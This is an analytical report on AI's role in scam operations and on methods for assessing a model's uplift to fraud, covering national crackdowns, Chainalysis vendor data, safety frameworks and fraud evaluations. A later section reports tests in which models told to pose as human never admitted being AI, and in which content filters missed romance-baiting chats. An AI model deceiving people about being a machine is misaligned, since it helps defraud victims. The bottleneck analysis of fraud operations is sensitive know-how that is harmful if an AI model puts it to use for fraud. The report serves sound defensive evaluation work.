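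Government figures in BrokersView's *Thailand Reports Sharp Decline in Mule Accounts Following Expanded Anti-Scam Crackdown* show larger falls, of 77 percent in personal mule accounts, 88 percent in corporate ones and 66 percent in fraudulent transactions. If transactions fell by 66 percent and losses by only 40 percent, the average transaction grew by about three quarters. A company short of accounts would save those it had left for its largest payments, which would raise the average. But the figures cover slightly different periods and may not count the same frauds.

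Other signs point to a shortage of mule accounts. One member of a call-centre gang went to a victim's home to collect gold and 5.8 million baht in cash. Collecting in person is risky, and few gangs would do it if they had plenty of accounts. Officials have started sharing their list of mule accounts with gold shops and foreign-exchange dealers, presumably because they expect stolen money to go there next.

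None of these reports gives the price of a rented account, so the price test can't be applied. Police say they froze more than 40 billion baht in six months, but even at 80 million baht a day, victims' reported losses over that time would total less than 15 billion. The rest may be older money or the proceeds of other crimes. Cambodia was also emptying scam compounds in the same months, including some that targeted Thais. The freezes probably explain part of the fall in losses, but nobody can yet say how much.

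China has put pressure on mules for longer, with a police campaign since 2020 against people who sell or rent out their bank cards and SIM cards. The campaign may have made accounts scarce, which would help explain why launderers charge up to 60 percent in China and about 15 percent in the United States. But that comparison doesn't show whether charges in China rose after the campaign began. Chinese officials have told Thai police that many offenders moved abroad, where they still target Chinese victims as well as foreigners. The campaign therefore seems to have displaced some of the business without ending it.

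Britain gave banks a financial incentive to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims of authorized payment fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The refund takes nothing from the fraudster, so the rule reduces fraud only if the receiving bank, which now pays half, becomes quicker to close mule accounts, or the sending bank becomes more willing to stop a payment. A fall in victims' losses after refunds would therefore not show which step limits fraud. That would require data on the total fraudsters received, including payments in cryptocurrency, which the rule does not cover and fraudsters could switch to.

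### South Korea, where losses halved

South Korea has had the clearest fall in losses since language models became common in fraud. In the first seven months of 2026, police there recorded 7,940 cases of voice phishing, or fraud by phone, down from 14,707 a year earlier, and losses fell from 776.6 billion won to 361.4 billion (roughly $250 million), according to 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`* (2026). *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* (이, 2026) reports that losses were down by 57.5 percent by the end of September.

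The fall was speeding up. 이데일리's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어…24시간 상담·번호 선제차단 효과* (2026) gives 8,584 cases for the first eight months of the year. Subtracting the total for the first seven months leaves 644 for August, about 70 percent fewer than the roughly 2,100 calculated the same way for August 2025. Late reports may raise the August 2026 figure somewhat.

One possible explanation is the financial authorities' new system for suspending suspect accounts, which 이 credits for the fall. Banks may also have become better at catching fraud. Five large banks confirmed 8,760 fraudulent transactions in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). They flagged only 40 percent more transactions, so more flagging alone does not explain the doubling. But banks would also catch more if there were more fraud, and losses in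 the first seven months of 2025 were more than double those in the same months of 2026.

The police credit measures against the scam calls themselves. A gang that cannot get its calls answered has fewer victims, even if it controls many accounts. The police used AI to filter suspicious phone numbers, targeted devices that disguise where a call comes from, and opened a 24-hour reporting centre. Telecompaper's *South Korea steps up telecom coordination to combat voice phishing* describes upgrades to the system for suspending numbers.

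The limit on labour also changed. A joint team of Korean and Cambodian police detained 289 suspects in a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Joint team of S. Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026). Gangs that phone Koreans need workers who speak Korean well, and they are much harder to replace than workers who paste translated text.

The figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Cases fell by 46 percent and the average loss by only 14 percent, so most of the improvement came from fewer completed frauds. Blocked phone numbers, missing workers and suspended accounts could each explain that drop. We would need to know the number of attempts, because blocking phone numbers should reduce the calls that reach people, while suspending accounts should leave the calls unchanged and stop more of the payments. It would also help if the measures had started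 at different times in different regions or banks.

Still, Korean losses fell even as models improved, so better models do not make rising losses inevitable. Either the models had done little to help this kind of fraud, or other limits tightened by more than the models relaxed the ones they affect. The gangs may also have turned to people in other countries, so their total takings may not have fallen.

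### Operations that pay AI vendors

The most quoted evidence that AI increases scammers' takings is Chainalysis's comparison of scam operations that had visibly paid Chinese AI vendors in cryptocurrency with operations that had not. Burns Koven reports the results.

| | Payments to AI vendors visible | None visible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
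| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis infers that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. Comparing operations that buy AI tools with those that don't cannot support either claim, because the two groups differ in many other ways. A company with 300 staff has more money for software, and more use for it, than a crew of six, and it would take in more even if the software did nothing.

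Two results from the same method show how misleading such comparisons can be. Scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) were 688 times as "effective" in dollar terms as other scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A small crew could not plausibly multiply its income by 688 by buying a kit.

Tracing adds another bias. Analysts know only some of an operation's addresses, and the more they know, the more likely they are to spot a payment to a vendor. Suppose 900 small operations each received $400,000 and have 5 known addresses, while 100 large ones each received $4 million and have 100 known addresses. All of them use the same AI tools, and each known address has a 2 percent chance of revealing a payment. Analysts would then find a payment for about 10 percent of the small operations and 87 percent of the large ones.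 The operations with a visible payment would have received $2.2 million on average and the others $460,000. That is a ratio of 4.8, slightly higher than the one Chainalysis found, even if the AI tools had no effect on takings.

A third problem is that the vendors sell face-swapping software and other deepfake tools as well as language models, so even a real effect might come from video calls rather than from cheaper conversation. If AI does raise takings, however, the comparison understates the difference between the two groups, because many scammers pay for AI by ordinary means and are counted in the group without visible payments.

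The table also gives little support to the claim about persuasion. Dividing daily takings by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for operations with visible AI payments and $133 for the rest. These figures are rough because they divide a median by an average, but they suggest that the first group receives many more payments of about the same size. The additional payments could come from more conversations per worker or just from more workers.

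Totals over time show no obvious effect either. Payments to AI vendors grew by 1,900 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, from what must have been almost nothing, according to Chainalysis research that The Hacker News cites. But cryptocurrency scams took more than $12 billion in 2021 and about $12 billion in 2024. Takings rose in 2025, but so did the average payment, from $782 to $2,764. If these averages cover the same payments as the totals, the number of payments fell by more than half. Models that let each worker handle more victims should have increased that number. A shift from small scams to large ones could hide such an effect, and without AI total takings might have fallen.

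Better data could separate the effect of buying software from existing differences between operations that buy it and those that don't. Chainalysis can date each payment to a vendor, so it could compare the change in an operation's takings after its first purchase with the change over the same period at operations of similar size and growth that had not yet bought anything. If a buyer's daily takings rose from $4,000 to $5,000 while those of similar operations rose from $3,800 to $4,600, the estimated effect would be $200 a day, not $1,000. This estimate could still be too high if operations buy software when they are about to expand for other reasons.

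A change that the buyers did not choose would be an even better test. The software seller 007TG closed in December 2025. If its customers' income then fell compared with that of similar operations using other software, the tools had probably been raising it. The test would work only if customers could not switch to another product within days. It would also have to compare operations in the same area, because 007TG closed during Cambodia's raids.

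To learn which step limited the fraud, analysts would also need to track the company's money after the purchase. If conversation was the limit, takings should rise. If cash-out was the limit, the company would hold more conversations without taking in much more, and would probably pay its launderers a larger share. Payments to launderers appear on the same blockchains as payments to AI vendors, so analysts could look for both.

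### How strong each inference is

| Change | Step it affected most | What followed | What it implies, and how strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai power cut, February 2025 | Places to work | Daily cases down by up to 38 percent, then losses rose again | Companies had few spare sites for some weeks: moderate |
| Cambodian raids, 2025–26 | Workers and places to work | Many sites emptied, companies moved, experienced workers sought jobs | Conversation workers are replaceable within months: moderate |
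| Chinese New Year, every year | All work done by people | Romance-baiting payments drop within days | People near the payment still matter: moderate to weak |
| Huione and Tudou closures, 2025–26 | Places to hire launderers | Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled | No single marketplace is a limit: strong. Launderers are plentiful: weak |
| Thai account freezes, 2025–26 | Receiving accounts | Reported losses down by about 40 percent | Accounts had little slack: moderate to weak |
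| Chinese campaign against rented cards, since 2020 | Receiving accounts | Laundering charges of up to 60 percent | Accounts became more expensive: weak |
| British reimbursement rule, since 2024 | Banks' willingness to stop payments | Banks bear most of the loss | None without data on what fraudsters received |
| South Korean measures, 2025–26 | Phone numbers, accounts and workers together | Losses down by 57.5 percent | Losses can fall while AI spreads: strong. Payment controls were the cause: weak |
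| Purchases from AI vendors | Conversation and video calls | Buyers take 4.5 times as much as others | AI raised takings: very weak |

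## What this means for assessing a model's uplift to fraud

Fraud operations that pay AI vendors take in more money than others, but this could have many causes, so data on takings can't yet show how much a model contributes. Developers and governments instead use tests and the misuse they discover to estimate uplift, the harm people can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. Most of the tests measure what a model can and will write, and very few measure whether its help comes at the step that limits how much a fraud organization can steal.

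### How developers and governments assess fraud now

Developers deal with fraud mainly through usage rules and investigations. OpenAI prohibits using its models' output for fraud or scams, bans accounts it catches breaking this rule, and shares what it learns with other companies. Its threat reports are some of the best evidence of what scammers do with commercial models, but they describe misuse after a model's release and don't show what the next model will add.

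Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out the dangerous capabilities they look for before release, mostly leave fraud out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, and ordinary fraud is hardly novel. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and misuse investigations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because a model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

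OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a category for harmful manipulation. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. The severe harms the framework covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. At $20,000 per victim, a fraud would need 50,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and they would all have to count as one incident. Scams could therefore cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year without any single scam meeting that threshold. The framework covers theft by a model acting on its own as a loss-of-control risk, but it has no category for models that help people commit fraud.

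Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google's definition of manipulation, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), refers to changes in beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts". That could include investing one's savings, if Google chose to test it. In its manipulation study, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model or a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again.

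Developers publish test results in the system cards that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the evaluations under the company's scaling policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 also includes tests of single requests, both harmful and benign. These tests can show whether a model agrees to write an obvious scam message, but a romance-baiting conversation consists of thousands of messages that each look harmless.

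The most detailed public test of whether models help with fraud comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts to test 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each test was a fixed sequence of 12 requests, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. Another model graded the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on how usable they were and how far they went beyond what a web search would find. Of 20,088 graded answers, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2 for usability, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6 percent were ready to use or better. That share was 22.5 percent for two open-weight (freely downloadable) models with their safeguards removed.

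Mai and colleagues conclude that the information current models provide adds relatively little to fraud, unless users make extensive efforts to get around the safeguards. That is reasonable, but scam companies mostly use models for things other than information. A worker who has a model translate a message into Spanish learns nothing about fraud from it. The study's six stages also leave out cash-out. The researchers didn't measure what a web search would find, and relied on experts' judgment instead. The scores also depend as much on whether a model refuses as on how capable it is. A small model with 8 billion parameters had the highest predicted usability score, probably because it rarely refused.

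The scores differed very little between lone beginners and people in organized groups. But the same answer can help a beginner much more, because a beginner may have no other source of a convincing script, while a scam compound has had manuals for years.

### Compared with what

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that an assessment should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing technology makes possible. They propose six steps for assessing open-weight models, but the steps suit any model. The assessor identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

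Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of targeted phishing, for example, did not cover existing defences or provide evidence of marginal risk. An email filter may block a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, so showing that a model can write such messages is weak evidence of how many more people will fall for them. An incomplete study doesn't establish that the model adds risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that it isn't necessarily wrong.

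The measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. A current model gives a scam company excellent translation and patient replies in dozens of languages compared with the tools of 2021, but it may add almost nothing to last year's open-weight models. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which keeps the standard from shifting with each release. If ten models in a row each raised fraud by 7 percent over the one before, every assessment against the previous model would show a small effect, but fraud would almost double. An assessor deciding whether to release one model needs the recent baseline, and a government planning its defences needs the older one as well.

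### A method from cyberattacks

Google DeepMind's method for assessing how much a model helps cyberattackers considers where that help would matter. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in attacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack. They looked for the expensive phases of an attack, tested a model on skills needed in those phases, and proposed combining the results into a measure of how much cheaper the model makes the attack.

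Ten security experts at Google estimated how much work and money it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. Preparing the malicious software or other means of attack was the most expensive phase, at about 36 percent of the total on average in the cases where it was a bottleneck. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at skills such as avoiding detection but only about 6 percent of attempts to exploit software flaws, a difference that an average over all the challenges would hide.

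The method needs one important change before it can be used for fraud. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's resources. With seven phases, the average share is about 14 percent, so an attack will usually have several bottlenecks. This definition makes sense for a single attack, where any saving lowers the total cost. But a fraud company repeats the same work every month, and its most expensive step may have capacity to spare. In the Myanmar division where conversation occupied 87 percent of the staff, it would easily pass the 10 percent test even if the company were limited by a shortage of receiving accounts.

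OpenAI's governance framework uses a criterion closer to the binding constraint, though only for cyberattacks. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives small organizations substantial help by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

For fraud, the extra takings per month can be written as

*U* = *V* × [min(*L*₁, *C*₁, *K*₁, *R*₁) − min(*L*₀, *C*₀, *K*₀, *R*₀)]

where *V* is the average sum taken per fraud, and *L*, *C*, *K* and *R* are again the numbers of frauds a month that leads, conversation, closers and receiving accounts can support. The capacities marked 0 are those the organization could reach with the best tools it can already get. Those marked 1 include the new model.

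The formula shows why common measures can mislead. Suppose an organization's receiving accounts limit it to 35 frauds a month, while its conversation workers could support 60. A more persuasive model that raised the workers' capacity to 72 would do well on a test of how much it changes attitudes, but the organization would still complete 35 frauds. It would steal more only if the model also persuaded each victim to pay more, which that test doesn't measure. If each victim paid $22,000 instead of $20,000, the organization would take an extra $70,000 a month.

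Measuring message quality has the same weakness. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 percent of older volunteers. A higher percentage would give account thieves more passwords, but no more money if they were short of mules. Refusal rates measure whether a model recognizes harmful requests, but the most useful requests in fraud often look harmless. None of these tests would flag friendly conversation in many languages, yet it could be the most valuable thing a model offers an organization short of people who can write.

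### A compound

Conversation limits the invented organization, here a romance-baiting company in a compound, to 30 frauds a month. The next limits are receiving accounts at 35, closers at 40 and leads at 50. For a real company, an assessor would have to infer these limits from prices, workarounds and the other signs of scarcity.

The next task is to measure how much labour the new model saves. Volunteers could play the conversation workers, with and without the model, and talk to other consenting volunteers. The test would measure the hours of work needed to bring one person to a given level of trust. The seven-day trust experiment measured trust but not the hours saved. If the model halved those hours, the same workers could support 60 frauds a month instead of 30. At $20,000 each, the additional 30 would suggest an uplift of $600,000 a month.

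That figure does not account for the other steps or the tools the company already has. Other volunteers should do the same work with a free chatbot and with a good open-weight model. Suppose these tools support either 33 or 42 frauds a month. The table shows how many frauds the new model would then add under three assumptions about the later steps.

| Later steps | Existing tools support 33 | Existing tools support 42 |
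|---|---|---|
| Accounts fixed at 35 | 2 | 0 |
| More accounts for sale, closers fixed at 40 | 7 | 0 |
| More accounts for sale, new model raises closers to 50 | 17 | 10 |

The uplift is between zero and $340,000 a month. Even the highest value is little more than half of the first estimate. The assessor can narrow the range by finding out how good the existing tools are and whether the model helps closers. The supply of accounts is harder to determine from outside, and launderers' fees are probably the best guide to it.

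This calculation is also more informative than applying the headcount range of 1 to 7.7, because it includes what the company can already do. But every capacity is uncertain, and a company short of accounts will look for ways around the shortage. An assessor should therefore publish a range of results and the assumptions behind it instead of a single score.

### A small crew

Suppose six people in an apartment run romance scams and collect payments through an outside "picker". Writing every message themselves, they can hold enough conversations for three frauds a month, or perhaps four with a free chatbot. They can find enough leads in the languages they speak for five frauds a month. The picker can handle eight payments a month, and the members could close 12 frauds a month if they no longer had to write all day.

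Suppose a new model can run the conversations almost by itself, in any language. Conversation and leads then stop being limits, and the crew completes eight frauds a month, as many as its picker can handle. At $20,000 each, the four extra frauds give an uplift of $80,000 a month. This is less than the compound might gain, but it doubles the crew's takings.

The new model would add nothing if the crew could have built the same system from an existing open-weight model, like those that ran romance scams in simulation. But six people without a programmer may not be able to give a model memory, realistic timing and a connection to a messaging app. A useful test would give volunteers with no technical training a few days to use each model to build a harmless version, such as an agent that keeps up friendly conversations. For a crew like this, a model's ease of use may matter more than its intelligence.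 A commercial vendor's safeguards may also be more effective against this crew than against a compound, which can employ its own technicians.

Crews depend on the same launderers, so the result for one crew can't be multiplied by the number of crews. If 100 crews each tried to complete four more frauds a month, launderers would have to handle 400 more payments. If they could handle only 100 more, total fraud would rise by only 100. An assessment should also count people who would not have started a crew without the model. They took nothing before, so all their frauds count as uplift, except those in which another group would have defrauded the same victim.

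### An account-takeover group

Suppose an account-takeover group gets 300 usable passwords a month but has only enough mules for 20 transfers of $9,000, so it steals $180,000. If a model that writes better phishing messages doubles the number of passwords to 600, the group still steals $180,000 because it has only enough mules for 20 transfers.

A model could help more by recruiting mules. If its messages brought in four more mules a month, and each made one transfer, the group would gain $36,000. But recruiting messages are short and repetitive, and an older model could probably write them about as well, in which case the new model's uplift is close to zero. If few suitable people are available, neither model would add many mules.

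Forged identity documents could change the result. Suppose a model that generates images and video lets the group open ten accounts a month without recruiting anyone, and each account receives five transfers before the bank freezes it. The group could then make 70 transfers instead of 20 and take an extra $450,000. A developer could test whether a model's forgeries pass identity checks by working with banks that agree to examine them. The developer would learn much more about account takeover from this than from another test of phishing emails.

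The group might also switch to another kind of fraud. If it can use a model to persuade account holders to make payments themselves, it no longer has to make unauthorized transfers that the bank will reverse. The assessor would then have to treat the group's activity as authorized payment fraud, in which conversation matters far more.

| | Compound | Small crew | Account-takeover group |
|---|---|---|---|
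| Binding step | Conversation | Conversation and languages | Mules |
| What a one-stage test might show | Conversation capacity doubles | Conversation runs almost by itself | Phishing yields twice as many passwords |
| Extra takings per month | $0 to $340,000 | $0 to $80,000 per crew | $0 from phishing, up to $36,000 from recruiting mules, perhaps $450,000 from forged identities |
| Most useful thing to find out | How good existing tools are, and whether the model helps closers | Whether people without technical skills can set it up | Whether forged documents open accounts |

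The figures are invented, so readers can't use them to rank the three threats. The table shows how the same model can be important to one group and almost useless to another, and which tests would distinguish these cases.

### What the safeguards missed

An assessment also has to consider how much a developer's safeguards reduce the uplift. Gressel and colleagues tested two kinds of safeguard, and both failed on romance-baiting.

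The first was the expectation that a model will admit to being an AI when someone asks. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions they had written for their own chat partner, which told it to pass as human. They then asked each model five questions that an ordinary suspicious person might ask, repeating each one 20 times. In 300 trials, no model admitted to being an AI. The trials all used the same instructions, and the models are now generations old, so the result doesn't show how often newer models would admit it.

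Fully automated fraud would be harder if models reliably disclosed that they are machines. Disclosure would do little about the way most compounds use models today, because a worker sits between the model and the victim and can answer no if the victim asks whether they are talking to a machine.

The second safeguard was content filters, which developers use to detect harmful text. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had a model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of the contact and trust stages. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40 percent of them for realism. The researchers also generated 250 dialogues for each of two other scams and 250 ordinary chats, then ran everything through three filters.

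| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues counted no true detections of romance-baiting, because every flag was for the wrong reason. OpenAI's filter, for example, flagged a teasing compliment as harassment. OpenAI and Google designed their filters to catch abusive language, and both also missed the other scams, so their results are unsurprising. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but the friendly romance-baiting conversations contained nothing overtly harmful for it to flag.

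OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues and only one of the ordinary chats. If real frauds showed the same difference, even wrong flags could help investigators choose which accounts to examine. But the difference may come from flirting rather than fraud, and the study had no genuine romances to check this. The filters also judged each message separately, whereas Gressel and colleagues recommend looking at whole conversations for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money.

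### What a vendor can see, and the cost of blocking

Scammers often discuss money with victims outside the chats a model's vendor can see. When a conversation worker hands a victim to a closer, the vendor whose model helped build the victim's trust may never see the request to invest. Even when chats mention payments, a vendor such as OpenAI can't see whether the victim paid.

This is harder when scammers use models through software sellers instead of directly from the developers. C4ADS (2026) found that KT Smart Translation, a product scammers used, relied on four translation services powered by language models. A staff-monitoring tool from 007TG combined more than 20 American, Chinese and French models. Each model developer would see only part of the work, possibly mixed with text from the seller's lawful customers.

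Other companies can see parts of a fraud that a model's vendor can't. A messaging platform can see how many strangers an account contacts, and a bank or exchange can see the payment. *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) reports that Meta banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Meta both found activity linked to what looked like the same kind of operation in Cambodia, and OpenAI shared its findings with others in the industry. Matching such records could link a friendly chat to a theft, but it would also mean sharing information about innocent customers.

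The risk of being monitored affects which models scam companies use. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that their bosses strictly forbade Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Commercial vendors elsewhere may be able to deter some companies by monitoring use, unless the companies switch to open-weight models run on their own computers.

Blocking friendly conversation or translation outright would hurt far more honest users than scammers. Couples who don't share a language use translation, and lonely people talk to chatbots for company. If one long, friendly conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, a detector that catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of other conversations would flag 90 frauds and about 4,000 innocent conversations in every million. Only about one flag in 45 would be correct.

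A vendor would make far fewer mistakes if it acted only after several flags on the same account, instead of judging each conversation separately. The same detector would flag a worker with 40 victims about 36 times, while it would flag an honest user with 40 conversations 0.16 times on average. Some honest users may still write in a way that repeatedly triggers it. Professional translators and dating agencies also have many conversations at once, so a person should check before the vendor closes an account. This method would miss a company that spread its conversations over many accounts.

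Platforms have a similar reason to hold back. Jacob Sims, an expert on transnational crime, told Ang that tech firms are no more aggressive than they need to be because they might shut out legitimate users. He said banks lose money and trust whenever a customer is scammed, so their interests are better aligned with the victim's. Safeguards at the payment step also catch frauds that didn't involve a model.

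### Harm that losses leave out

A model can do harm even if victims lose no more money in total. If conversation costs scammers less money and they approach many more people as a result, the majority who never pay may still spend weeks on a false friendship. After seven days in the trust experiment, one participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," even though nothing had been stolen and a researcher was there to explain.

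Automation could help or harm trafficked workers. In the compound whose accounts limit it to 35 frauds a month, a model that doubles each worker's output would let 35 workers do more than 60 did before. An assessment that counted only stolen money might find almost no uplift, even though the compound would no longer need 25 of its workers for conversation. The company might release them or buy fewer people in future. It could also sell them to another compound, demand ransoms from their families or make them work on a different fraud.

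Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst at Interpol, expects traffickers to use their networks for other purposes. "We cannot really say that AI will end trafficking," she told Ang. Her prediction is plausible because the recruiters, smugglers and corrupt officials would remain, but it is too early for evidence. If captives were valuable because they could hold conversations, their price should fall and fewer recruiters should find the trade worthwhile.

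The workers who remain may also have less freedom, because monitoring software like 007TG's could let fewer managers supervise a room. An assessment could record such effects separately from losses, for example as changes in how many people are held and how many hours they must work. The figures could come from survivors' accounts and from the prices at which workers are sold.

Ling Li, a researcher who worked with Gressel, worries that governments will lose interest in scam compounds once fewer of their own citizens are trapped there. Kidnappings and killings of foreigners have driven much of the pressure on Cambodia and Myanmar. Li also expects the police to find fewer informants. Researchers would have fewer sources too, because much of what they know about fraud companies comes from people who escaped.
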